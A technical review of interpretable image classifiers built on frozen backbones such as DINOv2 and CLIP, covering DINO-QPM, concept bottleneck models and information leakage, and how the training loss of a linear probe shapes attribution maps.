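With a ResNet-50 on CUB, requiring exactly five features per class gave 85.1% accuracy, compared with 84.3% when five was only the average. The penalty on similar features added about half a point, while the preference for small areas made little difference. Solving the program took 210 minutes, and the retraining that followed took 78 minutes.

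### What each loss does

The first stage of DINO-QPM's training minimises the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy) plus a diversity loss. The retraining stage adds two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} + 5 \cdot \underset{p,d}{\text{mean}}\,|F_{p,d}| + \underset{d}{\text{mean}}\,|f_d|$$

The diversity loss first rescales each feature's map so that its peaks stand out, and weights it by the feature's importance for the predicted class. At every patch, it then counts only the strongest feature:

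$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_p \max_d \hat{S}_{p,d}$$

Two features therefore lower the loss more when they peak on different patches than when they peak on the same patch, which pushes the five features of a class towards different parts of the bird.

The penalty on $|F_{p,d}|$ discourages all activity in the maps, so that activity remains only where it helps to classify the image. It mainly removes faint responses scattered over the background. The penalty on $|f_d|$ similarly discourages nonzero pooled values. The two penalties differ because positive and negative values in a map can cancel when averaged, so a feature could have a pooled value of zero and still have a cluttered map.

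### Accuracy and plausibility

Zimmermann and colleagues did not crop the CUB images. They measure plausibility as the share of the predicted class's combined map that falls on the bird, after widening the bird's outline by one patch.

| Classifier | CUB (%) | Cars (%) | Plausibility on CUB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frozen DINOv2* | | | |
| Linear probe on the CLS token | 87.9 | 91.7 | 42.6 |
| Adapter with a dense final layer | 78.1 | 92.9 | 32.7 |
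| Adapter with SLDD assignment | 84.6 | 92.9 | 78.0 |
| Adapter with Q-SENN assignment | 85.4 | 93.3 | 86.0 |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| *Finetuned ResNet-50* | | | |
| Dense final layer | 83.9 | 92.5 | 60.7 |
| QPM | 82.9 | 92.1 | 82.9 |

On CUB, DINO-QPM reaches 88.3%, beating the linear probe by 0.4 points, or about 23 test photographs. ComFe has the same accuracy with a backbone of the same size, but its head is about three times as large. But *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) reports 89.6% for its own probe, 1.3 points above DINO-QPM.

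The published probe's richer input (more layers and averaged patch tokens) may not be the only reason for the difference. Oquab and colleagues describe this input for probes trained by gradient descent, but their CUB and Cars results come from logistic regression on stored features. A richer input should also help on Cars, yet their 88.2% there is 3.5 points below the CLS probe in the table. The two probes also differ in training method, and the newer one uses a backbone with register tokens. DINO-QPM's accuracy is best described as similar to a probe's on birds and clearly better on cars.

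The probe's plausibility score of 42.6% does not show that it relied on the background. The probe classifies from the CLS token, which has no location, so any map for it has to come from the final patch tokens, which the probe does not use. A high score can also mislead. A version of DINO-QPM that classifies from the CLS token scores 99.2%, although its maps play no part in its decisions. Comparing DINO-QPM with the dense adapter is more informative, because both compute their class scores from the maps they display. Plausibility is 32.7% for the dense adapter and 95.0% for DINO-QPM.

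Zimmermann and colleagues calculated these scores on the training images. In the detailed results, the same column is headed "Faithfulness", although it measures only plausibility.

The 5.4-point lead over the finetuned ResNet-50 version of QPM on CUB does not show that freezing is better than finetuning, because the two models also differ in backbone and pretraining. DINOv2 had an advantage on CUB and Cars because Oquab and colleagues searched the web for images similar to each dataset's training images and added about a million per dataset to the pretraining data. They first removed near-copies of the training and test images. A frozen DINOv2 will probably do less well on subjects they did not search for.

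Freezing the backbone saves time. With stored patch tokens, a pass through the training data takes 6 seconds, compared with 40 for the ResNet-50. All 90 passes take about nine minutes, which may be less than the quadratic program takes.

### Why the sparse version is more accurate

Replacing the dense layer with one that assigns five features to each species raised accuracy on CUB from 78.1% to 88.3%. This is surprising because a dense layer can learn the same assignments and many other mappings. The gain is also not typical. It was only 1.1 points on Cars, and with the finetuned ResNet-50, accuracy on CUB fell by a point. The dense adapter did unusually badly on CUB, scoring almost ten points below a probe on the same backbone, which left a lot of room for improvement.

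Overfitting is probably part of the explanation. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, few enough for an adapter with 11 million weights to learn the branches and water in them. Average pooling includes every background patch in the score, and the dense model's low plausibility suggests that the background did influence its scores.

The two penalties apply only during retraining, so the sparse version benefited from them and the dense version did not. As Zimmermann and colleagues increased the penalty on the maps, both accuracy and plausibility rose. They suggest that this penalty forces the adapter to concentrate on the regions that matter for classification. So some of the ten points come from the sparse maps and 50 more passes of training, not from the sparse decision layer. A fair test would give a dense layer the same penalties and extra training.

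The assignment of features to classes also matters. The SLDD and Q-SENN versions use nearly the same training as DINO-QPM and differ mainly in how they choose features, but they score 3.7 and 2.9 points lower on CUB.

The sparse model also depends heavily on the adapter. Adding layers to the adapter greatly improves the sparse model but makes no measurable difference to the dense one. A dense layer can combine hundreds of poorly suited features, but a sum of five works only if the adapter has first produced features that suit the table. The 50 columns therefore describe what the adapter has learned about birds and may not correspond to anything in DINOv2 itself.

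An adapter may not always be necessary. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) uses a frozen medical backbone without an adapter and finds that about ten channels per radiological finding classify nearly as well as all the channels together. Setting a finding's channels to zero hurt the detection of that finding about 20 times as much as the detection of others. Detecting a given finding in a scan is easier with a few channels than telling apart 200 similar birds in photographs, and each finding can have its own channels instead of sharing 50 with all the others.

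### How few features are enough

Zimmermann and colleagues varied the total number of features from 20 to 60 and the number per class from three to seven. Accuracy on CUB stayed between 87.5% and 88.5% in 24 of the 25 combinations, and fell to 86.4% with seven features per class out of 20. The smallest combination, three per class out of 20, reached 87.7%. A "compact" version with four per class out of 40 matched the standard model's accuracy on both datasets.

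That helps readability, but it also raises a doubt about what the features represent. DINO-QPM's features behave almost like switches. Two bell curves fitted to a feature's values over all the training images, one for "off" and one for "on", do not overlap at all. Each species has something like a code of five switches. A flexible adapter might learn such a code even if the species sharing a switch had nothing visible in common. The feature would then mean "one of these 20 species" rather than a visible trait such as "yellow throat".

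*Class-independence*, the score meant to rule out such features, cannot do so. It is the share of a feature's activity that falls outside its most strongly associated class, and DINO-QPM scores 93.7% on CUB. A feature that was equally active for 20 species and inactive for the rest would score 95%, whether those species shared a yellow throat or were chosen at random.

The quadratic program makes an arbitrary grouping unlikely, because it assigns features that already correlate with the class. The ResNet-50 version also provides some evidence that similar species get similar rows. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of species most alike according to CUB's human annotations and measured how similar each model's descriptions of the paired species were. QPM scored 47.9%, against 23.4% for Q-SENN and 6.7% for PIP-Net.

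They acknowledge, however, that QPM's features respond to several unrelated things. They hypothesise that a feature has a single meaning among similar species and other meanings elsewhere, and support this with one example, a feature for red eyes. If they are right, the table is a good guide to how two blackbird species differ, but a column may not mean the same thing for a blackbird and a warbler.

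### Two blackbirds

Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird look much alike, and DINO-QPM gives them four features in common. Each has one feature of its own. For Brewer's blackbird this is feature 24, whose map lights up on the beak. If $f_r$ is the value of the rusty blackbird's own feature, the difference between the two scores is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{Brewer's}} - \hat{y}_{\text{rusty}} = f_{24} - f_r$$

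The four shared features cancel, so between these two species the classifier chooses Brewer's blackbird whenever feature 24 has the higher value. Birdwatchers also use the beak to tell the two apart, so the explanation is plausible as well as exact.

Such a comparison can predict mistakes. One QPM trained on ImageNet distinguishes Dobermans from Rottweilers only by features on the head, so it should confuse them when the head is hidden. Norrenbrock and colleagues show photographs in which this happens.

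But pairs that differ in a single feature are rare. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser et al., 2025) reports that they make up about 0.13% of the pairs in QPM's table for CUB. For most species, the user has to compare several features at once. CHiQPM adds a constraint to the quadratic program to create more of these close pairs. With a ResNet-50, it is slightly more accurate than QPM, reaching 85.3% on cropped CUB images.

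The map for feature 24 shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. It could be the beak's length, thickness or colour, or something about the rest of the bird that DINOv2 has mixed into the beak's patch tokens. Training makes this last possibility more likely. When two classes share four of their five features, only the fifth can separate them, so it receives nearly all of the training signal for correcting a mistake. In a small worked example with activity levels typical of CUB, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculate that this signal is roughly 4,000 times as strong for the distinguishing feature as for the shared ones. This pushes the feature to respond to anything typical of its species, not just to the trait that distinguishes that species.

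CHiQPM counters this with another loss term, which rewards all five features of the correct class equally. The term raised the features' agreement with CUB's annotated attributes from 3.0 to 3.8 on the group's own scale, with no change in accuracy. DINO-QPM does not use it, so its "beak" feature may well respond to more than the beak. Editing the beak and the plumage separately in photographs of Brewer's blackbird would show how much the feature responds to each.

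## Explaining frozen features through named concepts

*Concept bottleneck models* name their features in advance, unlike DINO-QPM, whose features have maps but no names. These models first score an image for concepts such as "red beak" or "striped wing", and a linear layer then predicts the class from those scores alone. A user can read the scores and correct them. If the model misses a red beak, the user can raise that score, which may change the prediction.

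*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained whole networks this way, on images whose concepts people had labelled. With a frozen backbone, only the layers after it can learn. If $z$ is the vector of $d$ frozen features, most later methods have the form

$$c = W_c\, z, \qquad \hat{y} = W_F\, c + b$$

Each row of $W_c$ is a direction in feature space that stands for one concept, and $W_F$ turns the concept scores $c$ into class scores. The methods differ mainly in where the rows of $W_c$ come from.

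Concepts are harder to predict accurately from features that were not trained to represent them. When *Concept Bottleneck Models* used linear probes to recover concepts from an ordinary network, the average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for a trained bottleneck. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness on CUB, where frozen CLIP features did poorly on subtle attributes such as beak shape.

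### Concept directions from labelled examples

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, learn each direction from 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. A linear classifier separates the two groups, and the vector $v_k$ perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's direction. The concept score is the projection of the image's features onto that direction:

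$$c_k = \frac{\langle z, v_k \rangle}{\lVert v_k \rVert^2}$$

Taking the example images from a different collection than the task's own images saves labelling, but the resulting directions may mean something else on the new task. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes for which they knew every concept exactly. Directions learned from abstract patterns recognised the concepts with 98% accuracy in such patterns but only 77% in the shape images. The final classifier was still 100% accurate because it had learned to predict classes from the inaccurate concept scores. Replacing it with the correct rule for deriving a class from its true concepts reduced accuracy to 21%.

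They also propose a way to predict poor transfer without concept labels for the new task. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the two image collections by their frozen features. The more accurate the classifier is, the less the directions can be expected to transfer. On four versions of the shapes data, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors.

### Concept names matched by CLIP

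With CLIP, the text vector of a phrase such as "stripes" can serve as the concept's direction, so no example images are needed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried this, taking their phrases from a public database of word relations. LaBo, a later method, has a language model write the phrases and then selects a subset. The concept score is the similarity between the image and the phrase.

These versions need CLIP as the backbone. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) extends the idea to any backbone by using CLIP as a teacher:

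1. A language model lists concepts for the classes, and filters remove unsuitable ones.
2. CLIP computes the similarity between every training image and every phrase, $\tilde{c}_k(x) = \text{sim}(e_V(x), e_T(t_k))$, where $e_V$ and $e_T$ are its image and text encoders. The backbone computes its own features for the same images.
3. Training adjusts $W_c$ until the scores $W_c z$ follow CLIP's similarities across the training images.
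4. A sparse linear layer learns the classes from the scores.

"Label-free" refers only to the concepts, since the last step still uses class labels. Some of the listed concepts are impossible to see, such as "loud music", an example from *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024). Their method uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, to find each phrase in the image and draw a box around it. They drop phrases that the detector never finds and train $W_c$ on the resulting yes-or-no labels.

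Automatic labels contain errors, but their number matters less than their pattern. If $\tilde{c}$ are the automatic labels and $c^*$ the true ones, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the trained $W_c$ is still optimal for the true concepts when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes z\big] = 0$$

that is, when the errors are unrelated to the features. Random errors then average out. After the researchers flipped 25% of the true labels at random, the model still predicted concepts with 98% accuracy. A labeller that marks "boat" wherever there is water makes a systematic error, and the concept layer learns it.

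On the shapes data, the learned classifiers were at least 99% accurate with every automatic labeller. When the correct rule was used instead, accuracy was 54% with labels from CLIP, 78% with DINOv3 and 4% with Grounding DINO, compared with 3% for guessing. Grounding DINO would probably do much better on photographs, because it learned from natural images and rarely recognised shapes on a white background. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by the average correlation between their errors and the features. This method ranks Grounding DINO first of the three, so the ranking is a poor guide on its own.

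### Directions found first and named afterwards

A *sparse autoencoder* reverses the order by finding directions in the frozen features before anyone names them. It learns to rebuild the feature vector from a much larger set of hidden units, only a few of which are active for any image:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, z), \qquad z \approx V u$$

Each column of $V$ is a candidate concept, and the matching entry of $u$ is its score. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the hidden layer is two to over 100 times as wide as $z$. Training needs no class labels or list of concepts.

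One way to name a column with CLIP features is to pick the phrase whose text vector is closest to it. Many columns get no reliable name. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts 140 valid concepts for one model, although the autoencoders in its case studies are eight times as wide as CLIP's output and have thousands of hidden units.

A classifier can use the hidden units directly. *CFM* (2026) computes them for each of 196 patches from a frozen CLIP encoder, takes each unit's maximum and mean over the image, and trains a sparse linear layer on these values. Using only the maximum gives the same accuracy on ImageNet and has the advantage of tying each concept's score to one patch.

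Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use the autoencoder only to propose names. For each hidden unit, a multimodal language model describes the training images that activate it most, and a language model condenses the descriptions into phrases and discards unsuitable ones. A selection step keeps the phrases whose CLIP text vectors $t_k$ together best rebuild the image vectors. Each new image then becomes a weighted sum of a few phrases:

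$$z = \sum_k w_k\, t_k + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{y} = W^\top \sum_k w_k\, t_k + b$$

The weights $w_k$ are the concept scores, and the classifier does not use the remainder $\varepsilon$. Some of the resulting explanations are strange. For a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, one of the top three concepts is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

### Accuracy compared with a linear probe

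Gong and colleagues compared their method, PCBM-ReD, with a linear probe and other concept models on CLIP ViT-L/14. Res-CBM is an earlier model that keeps adding concepts to fill gaps in its list. "Aircraft" is a dataset of images of different aircraft models.

| Classifier | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CUB (%) | Aircraft (%) | Average of 11 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.9 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 87.4 |
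| LaBo | 84.0 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 61.4 | 85.7 |
| Res-CBM | 83.0 | 83.0 | 79.3 | 54.7 | 83.4 |
| PCBM-ReD | 84.5 | 87.3 | 84.8 | 63.0 | 87.0 |

PCBM-ReD is on average only 0.4 points less accurate than the linear probe, probably because its weighted sum of phrases preserves almost everything in CLIP's vector. Without training on the task, ImageNet accuracy is 72.89% with the vectors rebuilt from phrases and 72.90% with the originals. A classifier that gets nearly the same input as a linear probe should be nearly as accurate, whether or not the phrases describe the image.

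Gong and colleagues' results with CLIP's ResNet-50 show that older methods lost more. DN-CBM (2024) finds concepts with an autoencoder and names them with CLIP.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CUB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.8 | 70.1 | 72.1 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck (2022) | 84.5 | 56.0 | 63.6 |
| Label-free (2023) | 86.4 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| DN-CBM (2024) | 87.6 | 67.5 | 68.4 |
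| VLG-CBM (2024) | 88.6 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| PCBM-ReD (2026) | 88.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

The rows do not all limit concepts in the same way. The VLG-CBM figures are identical to averages that Srivastava and colleagues published for models limited to 5 to 30 concepts per class, whereas PCBM-ReD limits the concepts per image and lets each one affect every class. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) limited all concept models to about 30 concepts per class, on ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-L/14, and the standard classifier was the most accurate on every dataset.

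### The residual connection

Yuksekgonul and colleagues worked with the same CLIP ResNet-50. Their first concept list had 170 entries, too few to tell 100 classes apart, and CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from the probe's 70.1% to 52.0%. They recovered most of the loss with a *residual connection*. They kept the concept scores and their weights fixed and trained a second predictor, $r$, on the backbone's raw features:

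$$\hat{y} = W_F\, c + b + r(z)$$

This raised accuracy to 68.0%. On skin-lesion images from the ISIC collection, where the model had only eight concepts, it raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.801, against 0.821 for the original classifier. (Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the eight concepts alone match the original there, but their own figures show a clear loss.)

The named part of the sum and the unnamed residual are both linear in $z$, so together they are an ordinary linear probe. Accuracy therefore returns to about the probe's level, but the explanation now covers only the named part. On CIFAR-100, at least 16% of the test images are classified correctly only because of the residual.

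Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual changes the prediction only when the concepts give the wrong answer, and leaves confident predictions unchanged. This is reassuring for images where the prediction stays the same, but where it changes, the listed concepts favour a different class from the one the model outputs. A model with a residual should therefore show how much of the winning margin comes from the named concepts. The user can also switch the residual off and see whether the prediction changes.

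### Information leakage

A model without a residual can still base its decision on unnamed information if the concept scores contain it. Suppose two species both have red beaks. The true value of "red beak" is 1 for both, so it cannot separate them. But if the model's score is usually 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for the other, the final layer can use that difference to separate them, and the user will think the decision was based on whether the beak is red.

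This is *leakage*. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it as a score $\hat{c}_k$ that carries more information about the class $Y$ than the true concept $c_k$ does:

$$I(\hat{c}_k; Y) > I(c_k; Y)$$

A concept's score can also carry information about other concepts. By this account, the residual connection is a form of leakage because it lets information outside the named concepts reach the decision.

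#### Random concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proved that a concept model can be accurate even if its concepts mean nothing. They filled $W_c$ with random numbers and asked how well a linear layer on $k$ such "concepts" can imitate a linear probe with weights $w$. The expected squared error is at most

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

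where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With at least as many random concepts as features, the final layer can undo the random matrix completely, much as $AU^{-1}$ undoes $U$ in EPIC. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that fewer may be enough. If the features really vary in only $m$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts can preserve everything.

They also tested this on CIFAR-100 with a frozen CLIP ResNet-50. Models with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random ones, so high accuracy is no evidence that the concept names are right.

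#### Limiting the number of concepts

As a remedy, Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts each class may use, because a few random directions cannot preserve much information. The table gives accuracy with an average of five concepts per class.

| Concept layer | CIFAR-100, frozen CLIP (%) | CUB, frozen CLIP (%) | CUB, ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5 | 25.4 | 68.9 |
| Label-free | 56.5 | 31.4 | 53.5 |
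| LaBo | 44.8 | 42.0 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7 | 60.4 | 75.8 |

The limit separates meaningful concepts from random ones with frozen CLIP features but not with the ResNet-18, where random concepts reach 68.9% and beat the label-free model by 15 points. That network had most likely already been trained on the 200 species, like the ResNet-18 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for CUB. After such training, almost any direction in feature space separates some species from others, so even five random directions per class are informative. The limit therefore works better with general-purpose features than with features already trained on the task.

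The limit also makes the displayed explanation more complete. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest concept weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free model's decisions and 81% of LaBo's. For VLG-CBM, which they had already trained with five concepts per class, it changed 0.12% of decisions.

#### Shuffled, revealed and irrelevant concepts

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests leakage in two ways. The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model, so any remaining accuracy cannot come from the concepts. The second replaces the model's concept scores with the true values, which should help a model that uses concepts as named. This raised the accuracy of three models trained on human concept labels but sharply lowered that of the label-free model, whose final layer had learned to use class information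 in the exact size of the scores. Part of the drop may instead come from a difference in scale, since the true values are 0 or 1 and the final layer was trained on similarities.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage using the concepts whose true values correlate most weakly with the class, where leakage should be easiest to see. It trains one classifier on the predicted scores for these concepts and another on their true values. If the classifier trained on predicted scores performs better, those scores contain information about the class that the concepts do not.

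A low leakage score is not enough to trust a model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures. Only ECBM had almost no leakage, and that was because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

#### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, asked how accurate a concept model could be if it relied only on its concepts. They gave classifiers the ground-truth annotations of 112 attributes for each photograph, but not the photograph itself. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while a standard concept bottleneck with a trained ResNet-18 reaches 72.6%. The annotations are noisy because only one person labelled each image, so 37.5% is a reference point rather than a ceiling. It also doesn't apply to models with other concepts, such as PCBM-ReD.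 Still, the gap is too large to attribute the bottleneck's extra accuracy to its concepts without further evidence.

One cause is that the usual training labels give every photograph of a species the same list of attributes, whether or not they are visible. A network can therefore predict every concept label correctly by recognising the species and outputting its list. These shared labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1, a common remedy for leakage, does not help because the list still identifies the species. A classifier trained on the bottleneck's scores was 69.0% accurate before rounding and 68.5% after.

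Another cause is that each score can draw on the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues trained a series of networks whose features cover smaller and smaller regions, and measured how well a linear probe could predict the species from the concept scores. The probe's accuracy was 72% with a ResNet-50, 43% when each feature covered 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% at 9 by 9. They trained these networks on the concepts, so the figures do not transfer directly to frozen backbones. But a frozen ViT's patch tokens also contain information from the whole image, which makes the same leak likely.

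Even scores based on small regions could rely on the wrong part of the image. When all photographs of a species shared the same concept labels, scores for body, wing and tail concepts often peaked on the head, the part that best identifies the bird. The peaks were more evenly spread when each photograph had its own labels. Saralajew and colleagues also cite a finding by Jeon and colleagues that concept scores in label-free models kept 87–90% of their value after the region showing the concept was deleted.

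#### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage would make most concept models useless, because real concept lists are incomplete. If a list of animal traits omits scales, a model that uses only the listed traits cannot reliably recognise reptiles. He proposes accepting leakage but training the model to be accurate when a user supplies all the true concepts, so that users' corrections still work.

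This is a good argument for letting experts correct the model, but a weaker one if the purpose is to explain the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain any model's decisions, whether or not the model is leaky. But without leakage, the gap shows up as lower accuracy, whereas in a leaky model it is hard to notice because the list of names looks plausible.

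### Do the concepts point to the right part?

If a concept names a body part, we can check the name by seeing where in the image the concept responds most strongly. For "red beak", that should be near the beak. Zhu and colleagues ran this check on CUB with DINOv2 backbones, using the "concept trustworthiness" measure that Huang's group introduced with its own concept model. The figures below are for the base-size backbone.

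| Model | Accuracy (%) | Localisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 90.06 | 15.63 |
| Huang's group | 87.43 | 45.95 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 3 prototypes per class | 87.04 | 41.18 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 5 prototypes per class | 88.18 | 47.04 |

The plain model is the most accurate but by far the worst at locating the named part. Building the concepts on part prototypes lowers accuracy by 1.9 points and triples the localisation score, though fewer than half of the responses are still in the right place. The lead over Huang's group is small and reverses with the small DINOv2 (44.97% against 47.33%).

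These results are probably not for frozen features. Zhu and colleagues' own method includes a trained transformer block. They do not say how much of the plain model's backbone they trained, but its accuracy suggests they trained some of it. On frozen features, a linear concept layer followed by a linear classifier can compute only what a linear probe can. Neither the probe in *DINO-QPM* nor the one in the original DINOv2 evaluation (89.6%) reaches the plain model's 90.06%.

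The comparison therefore shows that a concept model can be accurate even when its concepts respond to the wrong parts of the image. It does not show whether freezing the backbone makes this better or worse. Testing that would require training the same concept layer on frozen and finetuned copies of DINOv2 and comparing their localisation scores. These scores measure only where a concept responds, so a "red beak" concept could score perfectly by responding to the beak regardless of its colour.

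## Linear probes explained by attribution maps

A linear probe needs neither prototypes nor named concepts. It is transparent in a narrow sense, because the score for class $c$ is a sum of terms $w_{c,k}\,a_k$, one for each feature $k$. But the features have no names, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. Users therefore normally see an attribution map instead. Common methods differ in how they get from the class score to the pixels:

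- *Grad-CAM* goes back only as far as the last feature map. It weights each channel by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds up the channels and keeps the positive values.
- *Input×Gradient* multiplies each pixel value by the score's sensitivity to that pixel.
- *Integrated Gradients* averages this sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the photograph.
- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the class score among the inputs of each layer in turn, following fixed rules, until it reaches the pixels.

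People usually apply attribution methods without considering how the classifier was trained. Gairola and colleagues showed that the loss function strongly affects the explanations, even when it is used to train only the last layer.

### Why cross-entropy does not determine the map

The usual loss for a probe is cross-entropy. Training applies a softmax to the class scores and raises the probability of the correct class. Now add the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class. Every score changes by the same amount, $v^\top a$, which cancels:

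$$\frac{e^{(w_c + v)^\top a}}{\sum_j e^{(w_j + v)^\top a}} = \frac{e^{v^\top a}\, e^{w_c^\top a}}{e^{v^\top a} \sum_j e^{w_j^\top a}} = \frac{e^{w_c^\top a}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top a}}$$

The probabilities and the loss stay the same for every image, whatever $v$ is. But the contribution of feature $k$ changes from $w_{c,k}\,a_k$ to $(w_{c,k} + v_k)\,a_k$. Here is an example with two classes and an image whose features are (2, 1):

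| | Original probe | After adding (−3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the first class | (1, 0) | (−2, 2) |
| Weights of the second class | (0, 1) | (−3, 3) |
| Scores | 2 and 1 | −2 and −3 |
| Probabilities | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Contributions to the first class | (2, 0) | (−4, 2) |

Suppose the first feature responds to a bird's beak and the second to the branch under the bird. In the original map, the whole score comes from the beak. In the shifted version, the beak lowers the species' score and the branch raises it. A map that shows only positive contributions would highlight the beak for the original probe and the branch for the shifted one, although the two probes classify every photograph identically.

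Both maps divide up their own score correctly, but the prediction depends only on the differences between class scores. A scoring sheet like PIP-Net's has some of the same ambiguity, because giving every species the same extra points for a part doesn't change their ranking. A penalty on non-zero weights discourages such extra points.

This argument predates its use on probes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) pointed out that adding the same function of the image to all of a network's scores doesn't change its loss, whatever the function is. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used this to attack a VGG19 network, adding a term to every score that depended on one corner of the last feature map. Grad-CAM then failed to locate a soccer ball, although the network's probabilities stayed the same.

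### How binary cross-entropy removes the freedom

*Binary cross-entropy* (BCE) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. If $s_c$ is the score of class $c$, $y$ the correct class and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(s_y) - \sum_{c \neq y} \log\big(1 - \sigma(s_c)\big)$$

This loss is low only if the correct class scores well above zero and every other class scores well below zero. If the first class is correct in the example, cross-entropy is 0.31 for both probes, whereas BCE is 1.44 for the original probe and 2.18 for the shifted probe.

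Some shifts don't affect BCE on a single image. For example, adding (1, −2) changes the contributions but not the scores, because $1 \times 2 - 2 \times 1 = 0$. To have no effect on BCE in training, a shift would have to cancel like this on every training image. If the images' features vary in all directions, only $v = 0$ does.

### Results with frozen backbones

Gairola and colleagues froze each backbone and trained only the probe, so any difference between two maps for the same backbone comes from the probe. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the probe has about two million weights, roughly 8% of the network. They tested supervised backbones, three self-supervised ones (MoCov2, BYOL and DINO) and CLIP. They also tested ViTs and used datasets whose photographs contain several labelled objects.

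Their main test was the grid pointing game on 500 three-by-three grids, made from images that the classifier recognises confidently. Chance is 11%. With LRP, switching the loss raised the score on very different backbones:

| Backbone | Cross-entropy probe (%) | BCE probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52 | 92 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |
| Supervised | 9 | 32 |

Integrated Gradients and the built-in explanations of B-cos networks (described below) also improved. To show how little a probe's predictions determine its attribution map, Gairola and colleagues compared two probes that give the same probabilities for every image. One probe's maps scored 65.7% and the other's scored 11.9%, which is close to chance.

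The gains were not consistent for Grad-CAM or Input×Gradient, and results were mixed on a pixel-deletion test, which measures how the prediction changes as pixels are removed in the order given by the attribution map.

Gairola and colleagues conclude that the training of the classification layer matters much more than the pretraining method. The LRP scores support the claim that this training matters, but not that it matters much more than pretraining. With BCE, the scores range from 32% to 92% depending on the backbone, a 60-point spread that exceeds any gain from changing the loss. The result is therefore compatible with studies in which the backbone matters greatly.

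Switching the loss from cross-entropy (CE) to binary cross-entropy (BCE) should not reduce accuracy much, because training with either loss selects from the same set of linear classifiers. The switch may even help when whole networks are trained, as *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) found that BCE improved test accuracy in that setting.

### Does the arbitrary shift explain the gain?

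The derivation proves that cross-entropy permits a bad shift, but not that ordinary training produces one. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is

$$(p_c - y_c)\, a$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both sets of numbers add up to 1, so the gradients of all the classes add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the class weights, which keeps its random starting value. That value is usually small. A common penalty called weight decay would shrink it further, though Gairola and colleagues did not use one for their probes.

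Li and colleagues study an ideal case with weight decay and features that can move freely. At the minimum of either loss, the class weights add up to zero and have the same geometric arrangement, and the two solutions differ mainly in their biases (the constants added to each score). A frozen backbone cannot reach this state because its features are fixed, but the theorem shows that cross-entropy does not have to leave the weights in an arbitrary position.

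BCE helped Grad-CAM less reliably than it helped LRP, which is another reason to doubt that arbitrary weight shifts explain everything. On a ResNet with a linear probe, the Grad-CAM map is the class's weights applied to each cell of the last feature map, with negative values removed. Shifting the weights changes this map directly, as the soccer-ball attack showed, so if arbitrary shifts were the full explanation, BCE should have helped Grad-CAM just as reliably.

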